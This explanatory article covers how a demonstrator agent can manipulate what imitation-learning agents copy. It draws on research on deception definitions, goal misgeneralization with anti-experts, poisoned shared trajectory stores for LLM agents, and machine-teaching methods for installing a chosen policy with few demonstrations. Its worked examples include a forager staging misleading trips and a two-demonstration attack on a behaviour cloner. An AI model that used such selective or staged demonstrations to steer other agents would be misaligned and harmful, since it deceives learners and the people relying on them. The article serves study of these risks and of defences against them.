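# Agents that manipulate what other learning agents copy

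## What does it mean to manipulate what another agent copies?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acquires a skill by observing another agent that already has it. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and lately for language models that carry out tasks on a computer. The agent being copied is the demonstrator, whether or not it means to teach, and the agent that changes its behaviour because of what it sees is the learner. Copying spares the learner much trial and error, but it also gives the demonstrator some power over the learner. A demonstrator that knows it is being copied can steer the learner, which means choosing what to show so that the learner ends up doing what suits the demonstrator.

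### Reward, policy, and the ways of copying

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the standard definitions. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in some state $s$, moves to a new state, and receives a reward that measures how desirable $a$ was in $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$ is the record of one run. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A learner's own reward is the payoff it receives itself, as opposed to anything it infers from watching others.

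Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to copy. The learner cuts the demonstrator's trajectories into $M$ pairs of state and action, and fits a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that predicts the action from the state:

$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the policy's output, and the loss $\ell$ grows as that output differs more from what the demonstrator did. The formula includes no reward, and the method assumes, as Santana notes, that the demonstrator acts optimally. A learner that only clones therefore cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one that somebody chose to record.

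Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to infer a reward that would explain them, and the learner then acts on that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference between cloning and this method as one between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" it behaves as it does. Cloning goes back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands, while the inverse method dates from 2000. An inferred goal is useful because it still makes sense when the surroundings change. This also makes a wrong inference more harmful, because a learner with a false goal will pursue it competently in places the demonstrator never visited.

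Some learners copy without being told to. They train by reinforcement learning on their own reward, alongside a companion that already knows the task, and learn that following the companion earns them more reward. The survey *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes a navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which agents could follow a human demonstrator. Naive followers did well while the demonstrator was present and failed once it left. The agents learned to continue the demonstrator's plan alone after the experimenters gave them a memory and an attention bias towards the demonstrator, varied the layouts, and sometimes removed the demonstrator during training. Such a set-up doesn't guarantee a good companion, and the companion may even be an anti-expert, which deliberately performs the task wrongly.

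Developers still clone behaviour by fine-tuning language models on expert trajectories, which *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls a common strategy. Language-model agents can also copy without any training, by looking up a stored trajectory and reading it before acting. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a shared store of trajectories for 34 models. An agent searches it with its task description, its last few steps and what it sees now, and gets back the five steps that another agent took from a similar position. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the average success rate rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% with a trained ranking of the search results. On the web-browsing tasks of WebArena, it rose only from 18% to 20%. *XferAgent* (2026) also lets agents of different kinds reuse each other's experience, and *Learning from Others,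 Acting for You* (2026) pools experience across the agents of different users.

Kim and colleagues kept only successful runs in the shared store, but that filter checks whether a run completed its task, and a run can do that while also including steps that benefit its contributor. Thirty-one of the contributing models produced only 1.4% of the stored ALFWorld material but supplied nearly a third of what agents retrieved, so a demonstrator would not have to contribute a large share of the store to be copied. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for producers who contribute malicious trajectories.

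### The demonstrator's problem

All of these cases fit one formula. Let $D$ be the display, meaning everything the demonstrator lets the learner see, and let $L$ be the learner's way of turning a display into a policy. The demonstrator gets utility $U$ from the policy the learner ends up with, and pays a cost $C$ for showing what it shows. It therefore looks for

$$\max_{D}\; U\big(L(D)\big) - C(D).$$

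The demonstrator controls $D$ but can influence the learner's policy only through $L$, so it needs at least a rough idea of how the learner learns. A display that changes a cloner's policy may have no effect on a learner that tests everything against its own reward.

A well-meaning teacher solves this problem too. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) write it as minimising a "teaching risk" plus a teaching cost, subject to what the learner will learn from the examples. Their illustrations include a geologist who picks rock samples for students and a spammer who sends emails designed to shift the threshold of an adaptive filter. The same equations describe both cases, with different targets. If $U$ coincides with the learner's own reward, the best display is good teaching. The more the two differ, the more a skilled demonstrator can harm the learner.

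*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) examines a related trade-off. A regulator estimates an agent's profile from its choices and sets incentives accordingly, so the agent can imitate another profile to get better offers. The paper defines a cost of manipulation, and a manipulation advantage measured as the extra true utility the agent gains over acting honestly. A demonstrator's manipulation should also be compared with honest conduct, because a display that earns something may still earn less than ignoring the learner would.

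The means available to the demonstrator determine what it may put into $D$. In selective display, it shows some of its real trajectories and withholds the rest, so every record is true but the selection is misleading. In a falsified demonstration, it alters a trajectory or stages one that it would never have run without an audience. It can also change its own play, acting differently in rounds that count for both parties because the learner adapts to what it does. Staging and changed play differ in whether the demonstrator acts to produce a record or to play the game, but the border is not sharp, since a staged run also takes place and uses up real time.

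These methods differ in how much effort or reward they take from the demonstrator and in whether checking the records can expose them. Selecting which past runs to show takes little effort if the demonstrator has many of them, and an inspector who checks each record will find nothing wrong. Forging a record may also take little effort, but the record conflicts with what happened, so a check can in principle expose it. A demonstrator that changes how it plays leaves an accurate record but gives up reward.

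### Two foragers and two patches

In an invented example, two foragers can visit two patches of food. Patch A holds 5 units a round and patch B holds 12, and foragers at the same patch share its food equally.

| Demonstrator at | Learner at | Demonstrator gets | Learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 6 | 6 |
| B | A | 12 | 5 |
| A | B | 5 | 12 |
| A | A | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At first the learner watches without foraging, so the demonstrator could eat 12 units alone at B each round. If it walks to A instead, for the learner to see, it gets only 5, so it loses 7 units on each staged trip. Suppose the learner clones the habit after three trips and then stops watching. From then on the learner goes to A, and the demonstrator returns to B. Because it no longer has to share B, the demonstrator gains 6 units a round (12 instead of 6), while the learner loses 1 (5 instead of 6).

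The demonstrator loses 21 over the three trips and gains 6 in each later round. Its net gain after $n$ later rounds is therefore $6n - 21$, which is $-3$ after the third and $3$ after the fourth. If the demonstrator discounts each round by $\gamma$, its loss from the trips is $7(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)$, and the later gains are worth at most $6\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, even if the learner never corrects itself. The gains exceed the loss only if $13\gamma^3 > 7$, or $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.81.

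The demonstrator could instead steer the learner in a way that sacrifices almost nothing. Suppose it has old records of trips to A, from days when B was under water. If it shows only those, it gains from the first round on. Changing its own play would not steer a learner that goes by its own reward, because wherever the demonstrator goes, B gives the learner at least 6 and A gives it at most 5. In this game, steering works only on a learner that trusts what it is shown and does not try B for itself.

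The kind of learner also affects how the mistake generalizes. If somebody moved patch A to the other side of the field, a cloner might keep walking to the old spot, while a learner that had inferred a preference for patch A would go to the new one.

### Manipulation and honest error

A learner can copy errors without anyone manipulating it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents follow retrieved runs closely when the new task resembles the old one, even when those runs contain mistakes. One of their agents used the small model GPT-4o-mini to answer clinicians' questions about health records. With a fixed memory of 100 entries, it answered 17% correctly. When it stored every run of its own, good or bad, it copied its own errors and accuracy fell to 13%. When it stored only runs that matched the correct answer, accuracy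 rose to 39%.

Telling these cases apart requires a definition of deception. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of research on agents that influence each other's learning, quotes two. Bond and Robinson define deception as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Whaley calls it a "distortion of perceived reality", which a deceiver can bring about by hiding what is real or by deliberately transmitting what is false. Because Bond and Robinson require a tendency to benefit the communicator, their definition excludes a mistake that happens to benefit them once. But it fits selective display awkwardly, because every record displayed is true. Whaley's definition covers that case because it includes hiding. Chelărescu adapts both definitions to learning agents, saying that one agent deceives others by hiding its true intentions or by deliberately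 convincing them that a sub-optimal strategy is in their best interest.

The word "deliberately" needs a test that works on machines. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a test based only on behaviour, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to an alternative policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The definition therefore excludes accidental misleading, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states explicitly. If the learner were guaranteed to go to A, a forager that sincerely believes A is the richer patch would still walk there, whereas the schemer in the example would stay at B and eat.

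*AI Deception*, a survey from 2025, draws a similar line without requiring intent. It counts a signal, which may be an action, as deceptive when the receiver's response can benefit the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. The sincere forager does not meet the last condition, because the learner comes to believe what the forager believes. Definitions based on belief are harder to apply to a behaviour cloner, which may have no estimate of what the patches contain. One has to infer the belief from its behaviour and say that it acts as if A were better.

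The amount of harm does not distinguish manipulation from honest error. The sincere forager keeps going to A, the learner joins it, and each gets 2.5 units, which leaves the learner worse off than the schemer does. Harm may not be necessary for manipulation at all. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort notions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and point out that some apparent manipulations of people arguably benefit them. If patch A held 7 units, the same three trips would lead the learner to a patch worth more to it than a shared B, but the demonstrator would still have an incentive, an intent and a hidden purpose. Steering as defined here includes that case, although the worrying cases are those in which the learner loses.

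The learner cannot apply either test, because it does not know the demonstrator's beliefs or how the demonstrator would act in a situation that never arises. Three recorded trips to A look the same whether the forager was sincere or not.

### A risk named in 2021

Most of Chelărescu's review concerns a different channel of influence. It stretches the term "social learning" to include algorithms by which agents give each other rewards, and covers how an agent could misuse them. In Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only if the players leave enough of them, an agent able to give unlimited rewards could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples. Such transfers change what the learner is rewarded for, while a display changes only what it copies. The difference can matter a lot to the learner. In the foraging example, a demonstrator that gave the learner 2 units a round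 to stay out of B would leave it with 7 units and keep 10, and both would do better than by sharing B. With the staged trips, the demonstrator keeps the whole gain, part of which comes from the learner's loss.

In his review, Chelărescu discusses a 2020 study by Ndousse and colleagues in which novices took cues from experts in the same environment. He points out that an expert could knowingly demonstrate behaviour meant to draw the novice into sub-optimal policies, though he cites no experiment in which an expert tried this. He also notes that the study assumed experts and novices had the same goals, and says future research should look at how to learn safely from experts whose goals diverge. Later work has begun to drop the assumption that the expert is reliable. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees the outcomes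 an expert obtains but not its actions, and proposes ways for the learner to infer when the expert is ineffective or compromised.

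## Why do trained agents follow a bad example?

The scheming forager needed a learner that trusted what it saw and never tried the other patch for itself. Reinforcement learning can produce such a learner, even though it rewards results and not imitation, because in many tasks the easiest way to get reward is to follow someone who already knows the way. Agents trained in such tasks learn to follow, and some keep following a companion that leads them the wrong way, even while they receive penalties for it.

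### How copying comes out of reward

Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put two agents in a small grid world with two rooms. In each episode, a goal lay in one of the eight corners. The teacher knew which corner and walked there, ignoring the learner. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal itself. When it could see the goal, it ended up performing equally well with or without the teacher. When the experimenters hid the goal from it, the learner did much better with the teacher present, because alone it could only search one corner after another.

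The formal reason is short. Split what the learner observes into a part $s_c$ that it can influence, such as its own position, and a part $s_{\neg c}$ that it cannot, such as the teacher's position. A learner that sees the teacher can still use any policy that ignores the teacher, so its best policy is at least as good as before:

$$\max_{\pi(a \mid s_c,\, s_{\neg c})} \mathbb{E}[V^\pi] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a \mid s_c)} \mathbb{E}[V^\pi]$$

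Here $V^\pi$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects, averaged over the possible goals. The gain is real if some function $\phi(s_{\neg c})$ recovers the active goal from the teacher's movements, because the learner can then follow the best policy for that goal. Training on reward therefore favours learners that pick up $\phi$. But $\phi$ describes how the teacher's behaviour relates to reward in the training environment, and that relation may not hold elsewhere.

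In one version of the experiment by Borsa and colleagues, the learner could see only its near surroundings. It learned to find the teacher, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. It did the same in a world of nine rooms without further training. But when the researchers removed the teacher, the learner mostly waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. They taught it to manage without the teacher by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 0.25 to 1.

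On harder tasks, reward alone may be too weak a signal to produce copying at all. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) uses a game called Goal Cycle, in which an agent earns 1 point for each of three identical-looking tiles it visits in a hidden order and loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. The first tile it visits always earns a point. Agents that trained alone learned to step on one tile and stop, and so did ordinary agents that trained alongside experts.

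Ndousse and colleagues explain the failure with the standard update for a policy with parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

$R_t$ is the reward still to come after step $t$. Suppose a novice watches an expert fetch a key and open a door, but earns nothing itself in that episode. Every $R_t$ is then zero, so the update is zero and the novice learns nothing from what it saw. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novice to predict the next image it would see, given the current image and its own action. An expert in view keeps moving, so good predictions require some model of where it will go. The prediction error changes the network even when no reward arrives.

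With this addition, the novices outscored the experts in most runs. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it once it had found the correct order. They learned to do this only because mistakes were penalized. When Ndousse and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the agents did not come to rely on the experts.

Reliance on experts also grew with training. One novice could at first solve the game alone, but after about 500,000 episodes with experts its solo score fell, because it had stopped exploring when no expert was there. Switching to 75% solo episodes preserved the ability to play both alone and with experts. Ndousse and colleagues also helped the novices choose whom to follow. Each agent's colour shifted from red to blue as it earned rewards and went back to red after a penalty, so a novice could see who was doing well.

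### An agent built to follow and remember

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, moved the game into a simulated three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order. It earns a reward of 1 for the first sphere and for each correct one after that, while a wrong sphere gives a reward of −1 and restarts the count. Either direction around the cycle is correct, so with $n$ spheres a random guess at the cycle is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in twelve for five spheres. A scripted companion visits the spheres in the correct order.

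In the navigation experiment mentioned earlier, agents learned to continue a demonstrator's plan alone. Their attention bias came from an extra training task, tracking where the demonstrator was relative to themselves. The demonstrator vanished and reappeared at random within an episode, which rewarded agents for remembering the route. Agents without a demonstrator, a memory or the tracking task did not solve even part of the game.

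To measure how much an agent takes from its companion, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores when the companion stays for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$) and not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the companion's own score $E$:

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

An agent that ignores the companion scores near 0. An agent that only follows scores about 0.75, because it earns about $E$ with a companion that stays, half of that with one that leaves halfway, and almost nothing alone. An agent that follows and then remembers scores near 1.

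In a small flat world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, and then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by trying spheres itself. When Bhoopchand and colleagues made the worlds larger as the agent improved, the measure stayed above 0.7. They wanted this result because their aim was an agent that learns from others, but it also meant that the agent never learned to experiment, which it would need to do if its companion were wrong.

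Over 1,000 trials, every full cycle the finished agent completed went in the direction its companion had shown. It also copied errors. When the companion switched to a wrong order halfway through an episode, the agent followed it. When the companion showed a wrong order and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that order alone. The network's weights did not change during these episodes, so the agent held the mistake only in its short-term memory of what it had just seen.

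### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness in a controlled comparison. They placed the same trained agent in worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. Its companion was an expert, a bot that moved at random, or an anti-expert that always went to a wrong sphere next. The companion now stayed for the whole episode, and each pairing ran with 100 random seeds. The agent's observations included its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong.

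The agent kept following the anti-expert and collecting penalties, when ideally it would have registered the penalty at the second sphere and started looking for the right order itself. Shah and colleagues report that it did far worse than a random policy, which usually scores 0 or 1, as does standing still. The game's rules explain the gap. An agent that enters $k$ spheres behind a perfect anti-expert earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the others, a total of $2-k$. After ten spheres it has −8, whereas following an expert through ten spheres would have earned it 10. An agent that is better at getting around obstacles loses points faster when it follows an anti-expert, because it reaches the wrong spheres sooner.

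Shah and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary breakdown. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did little harm. With the anti-expert, it remained fully competent but used its abilities for the wrong end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one, even though training rewarded exactly the right thing. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal internally.

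Trained agents follow a bad example because the companion they trained with was always right. With such a companion, the rules "follow the companion" and "visit the right spheres" produce the same moves and earn the same reward. Training did vary the companion's speed and how often it vanished, but an agent that repeats what the companion showed before vanishing is still visiting the right spheres, so this did not separate the two rules. Since both rules earned the same reward, the agents learned the one that was easier to learn, which was following.

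One might still expect a long run of penalties to change the agent's course. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest thinking of such training as building an approximately Bayesian procedure into the network, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows what this would imply. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training companions that mislead, and let $\delta$ be the chance that an agent behind a good companion blunders into a wrong sphere anyway. If a misleading companion causes a penalty every time, the probability that the companion is misleading after $k$ penalties in a row is

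$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^{k}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this probability is 17% after one penalty, 80% after two and 99% after three. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it stays at zero after any number of penalties, because the agent attributes them all to its own mistakes. A real network may not follow this calculation exactly, since training doesn't determine how it will respond to inputs it has never seen. Still, the calculation shows why a visible penalty didn't protect the agent here, and why Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a wider variety of companions.

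Unlike a manipulator, the anti-expert followed a script, gained nothing when the agent failed, did not react to what the agent did, and made no attempt to hide its errors. A demonstrator with something to gain would probably not choose the worst possible order. It could lead the learner correctly most of the time and go wrong only when doing so benefited it, which would produce fewer penalties and so be harder to notice. The experiment therefore shows that the learner is vulnerable, but leaves open whether another agent would find and exploit the weakness. It also tested only one trained agent, and Shah and colleagues say that their examples reveal little about how common such failures are.

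### When the companion wants something else

Borsa and colleagues ran one test in which the two agents' interests were opposed. One fruit was worth 1 point to the learner and -1 to the teacher, and the other was worth the reverse. Only the teacher could tell them apart. A learner with a memory worked out which fruit the teacher was heading for and took the other one.

This learner used much the same means as the followers, and its companion's goal was directly opposed to its own. It was not misled, because it had trained with that companion from the start and had learned that the teacher goes to the bad fruit. A companion with opposed goals is therefore harmless, and even informative, as long as it behaves in use as it did in training. The learner can be misled if that behaviour changes after it has learned what to expect. For the followers, the change came when the anti-expert replaced the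 companion they had trained with. A companion that knew it was being watched could also change its behaviour on purpose, for instance by walking towards the good fruit until the learner had committed itself to the bad one.

No companion in these experiments, including Borsa's teacher, had a reason to manipulate what the learner copied. Borsa and colleagues call their test preliminary. In a simulation study from April 2026, the expert also had exactly the same goal as the learner, but the results are relevant to how long a bad companion's influence would last.

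### What stays after the demonstrator leaves

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) built copying into the learner as a fixed rule instead of letting it emerge. The learners searched a grid of 100 squares with four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. An episode ended when the learner obtained a positive reward, or after 40 moves. An expert was present for the first ten episodes and absent for the last ten. None of the learners tried to infer what the expert wanted or believed.

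Keßler and colleagues compared two ways of using the expert. In decision biasing, the learner mixes its own policy with a rule that moves it towards the expert:

$$\pi = (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{own}} + \omega\,\pi_{\text{towards expert}}$$

In value shaping, the learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward each action leads to, and adds a bonus $\kappa$ to the estimate for every action it sees the expert take. Each rule came in a version without a map, which learned only these estimates, and a version that also learned which moves lead where and used this map to rehearse routes between moves. All four kinds of learner beat the solitary ones while the expert was there. They came apart when it left:

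| Use of the expert | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | Fell below a solitary learner without a map | Kept improving and ended best |
| Value shaping | Stayed near the expert's level | Stayed near the expert's level |

The learner that only moved towards the expert, without a map, gathered experience along the expert's paths and had poor estimates everywhere else. The effect of value shaping lasted because the bonus had become part of the learner's own estimates. With a good expert, this is a clear advantage because the learner keeps the benefit without still needing the expert.

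In a second experiment, the closest they came to testing a bad expert, Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two reward sites just as the expert left. Some bonuses now pointed to the wrong place, and the value-shaping learners' scores dropped at first. All the learners with maps recovered. By the end, every kind of social learner except the decision-biasing one without a map had more accurate estimates than the solitary learners. An expert's outdated influence can therefore wear off when a learner keeps collecting its own reward.

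The update rule implies that a demonstrator that chose where to lead the learner could do more lasting damage. Suppose an expert had always walked to the 25-point site. On the last step into that site, each visit shrinks the leftover bonus by a factor of $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so after $m$ visits only $\kappa(1-\alpha)^m$ remains. The learner's estimate settles at about 25, which is correct, but its estimates for the paths to the 75-point site, where it has never been, stay close to their starting value of 1. The learner is rewarded at the familiar site and the episode ends there, so it would discover the better site only through a chance detour. Keßler and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their agents settled on one of two equally good routes and never updated their estimates for the other.

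This persistence determines whether misleading a learner is worth the demonstrator's effort. The forager's staged trips were worthwhile only because the learner kept going to the poor patch afterwards. A learner that only moves towards its companion would have to be led again every round, while one that turns what it sees into its own estimates needs leading only for a while. A learner that builds a map from its own steps is partly protected, because a bad guide can keep it away from parts of the grid but cannot give it false beliefs about the parts it has walked.

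## How few demonstrations does it take to install a chosen policy?

None of the companions in these experiments picked its moves for their effect on the learner's training. A demonstrator that did might need very few demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, where points below it are negative and points above it are positive. The learner needs about 1,000 randomly drawn labelled points to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which points to ask about, each answer halves the remaining interval, and about 10 questions are enough. A teacher that already knows the threshold needs only two points to teach it at any precision, one just below the threshold and one just above.

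Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the target can choose data that leads a given learner to it with as few examples as possible. The target's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that rules out every alternative for the learner. For an agent that copies behaviour, the examples are demonstrations and the target is a policy.

### A problem with a learner inside it

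Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to teach a learner that infers rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists features of a state, such as the colour of a cell. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ encounters each feature, so that the policy is worth $w^\top \mu_\pi$. A teacher with true weights $w^*$ and best policy $\pi^*$ then solves

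$$\min_D\; |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*\top}\big(\mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\hat\pi}\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat w = \mathrm{IRL}(D)$$

where $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the weights $\hat w$ that the learner infers. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint means solving the learner's own problem first. The constraint compares policies and ignores differences between the weights, since many rewards explain the same behaviour. Doubling every weight, for example, changes nothing about what is best to do.

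Brown and Niekum choose demonstrations by working out what each one rules out. This avoids a brute-force search, which would run the learner on every possible set of demonstrations. On a 9 by 9 grid with one recorded choice available per cell, there are $2^{81}$ such sets, or more than $10^{24}$.

Suppose the learner sees the demonstrator take action $a$ in state $s$, and assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Then $a$ must be worth at least as much as any other action $b$. Write $\mu^{(s,a)}$ for the discounted feature counts that follow from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The learner can conclude that

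$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } b.$$

Each of these inequalities keeps only the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. After several observed choices, the remaining weights form a cone. The weights that make a complete policy optimal also form a cone. Any weights in the target policy's cone suit the teacher, except those that give every state the same reward. The teacher therefore has to find the fewest demonstrations whose inequalities cut the learner's cone down to the target policy's cone, and it can do this without running the learner.

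### Six cells and one path

Brown and Niekum's smallest example is a grid of six cells with an exit in the top left corner. One cell is grey and the others are white.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| exit | grey | white |
| white | white | white |

The agent moves one cell at a time, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let $w_0$ be the reward for a white cell and $w_1$ the reward for the grey one. The target policy heads for the exit but avoids the grey cell, even from the top right corner, where the way around takes four moves and the way through grey takes two. For this to be optimal, the longer route must be worth at least as much:

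$$w_0\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4) \;\ge\; \gamma w_1 + \gamma^2 w_0$$

This simplifies to $w_1 \le (1+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)\,w_0 = 2.539\,w_0$. The only other inequality that matters is $w_0 \le 0$, because an agent that got positive reward from white cells would never leave. So if a white cell has a reward of $-1$, the grey cell's reward must be $-2.539$ or lower.

How much of this a learner can infer depends on where the path starts. If the demonstrator starts in the bottom right corner, it walks left along the bottom row and then up to the exit. A route through the grey cell would have been just as long, so the learner can infer only that grey is no better than white, $w_1 \le w_0$, and might still believe that all cells are equally good. If the demonstrator starts in the top right corner, it takes two extra moves to avoid the grey cell. The learner can infer both inequalities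 from that single path, and therefore the whole policy.

With only two weights, each cone can be measured as an angle. Both paths accurately show the same optimal policy, but the bottom-row path leaves a cone of 45 degrees and the path from the top right leaves one of 21.5 degrees. A learner that saw only the bottom-row path and picked a direction at random from its cone would have a 52% chance of picking weights that send it through the grey cell when it starts from the top right corner.

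### Choosing the fewest paths

Larger grids may require more than one trajectory. Finding the smallest sufficient collection is then a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the inequalities that bound the target cone, and each trajectory is the set of inequalities it implies.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm computes the target policy and its feature counts once and writes down all the inequalities. It then uses linear programming to find and drop any inequality that the remaining ones already imply. Next, it runs the policy from every starting state and lists which inequalities each trajectory would cover. Finally, it repeatedly picks the trajectory that covers the most uncovered inequalities, until all are covered.

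This greedy procedure is fast but can choose more trajectories than necessary. Suppose six inequalities remain, and one trajectory covers numbers 1 to 3, another covers 4 to 6, and a third covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy teacher takes the third because it covers the most, and then needs the other two as well, although those two would have been enough. Brown and Niekum state the guarantee as a factor of $1-1/e$, about 63%, but that figure bounds how much a fixed number of greedy picks covers compared with the best possible picks. For covering everything, the standard guarantee is that the number of greedy picks exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inequalities in the largest set.

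Brown and Niekum compared their algorithm with an earlier one that Cakmak and Lopes published in 2012. The earlier method also works with the cone of surviving weights, but it estimates the cone's volume by sampling random points and picks whichever demonstration shrinks the estimate most. They used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features for the comparison, and each demonstration was one choice in one cell.

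| Method | Choices shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |
| Random choices | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The older method shows the fewest choices because it stops too early. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner can conclude that they have the same value. The reward weights that are still possible then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume. Because the method measures uncertainty by volume, its measure falls to zero even if most of the reward is still undetermined.

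The row for random choices shows that about the same number led to a policy nearly as valuable as the selected set's, though it still took the wrong action in a tenth of the cells. The selected set itself covered about a fifth of the 81 cells, far more than the two points in the threshold example. On 100 random 10-by-10 grids, Brown and Niekum also found that one learner did almost as well by choosing its own questions as it did with the teacher's sequence. It asked about the states where its worst plausible loss was largest.

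### Two demonstrations for a cloner

Similar geometry applies to a behaviour cloner, which infers no reward, if its policy is simple enough. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that scores every action as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest score. For each action not taken, a demonstrated choice again rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The teacher has to cover all the edges of the resulting cone.

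Their example is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. Diamonds with more edges are more valuable. The player should take the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost one if several tie. There are $5^6 - 1 = 15{,}624$ nonempty boards, and two demonstrations teach the rule for all of them.

Two demonstrations are enough because the learner uses only two features, the slot's number and the number of edges, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. On the first board, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6. The teacher takes slot 1, which shows that one edge outweighs five slots, so $w_2 > 5w_1$. On the second board, two diamonds tie for best and the teacher takes the one further right, so $w_1 > 0$. No two slots are more than five apart, so these inequalities determine the learner's choice on every other board.

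Bharti and colleagues point out that the target policy need not be optimal. They assume only that some weights in the learner's model produce it. Suppose a manipulator wants the learner always to take slot 6, leaving the better diamonds to others. It can show one board where slot 6 is empty and slot 5 holds the best kind of diamond, and another where the two are swapped, and take slot 6 both times. These choices fit only weights under which a single step to the right outweighs any difference in edges, so two demonstrations are enough to install the bad rule too. The first is plainly a poor move, but a pure cloner has no reward signal and so cannot detect this. However, the manipulator could not teach this learner to take the second-best diamond wherever it lies, because weights that rank the second-best kind above the best also rank the third-best above the second.

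Finding the smallest set of demonstrations for such a learner is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. This difficulty gives little protection in practice. Bharti and colleagues show that the same greedy procedure comes within a factor of roughly $\log(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ of the minimum, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. On a family of test problems with known answers, it found the exact minimum each time.

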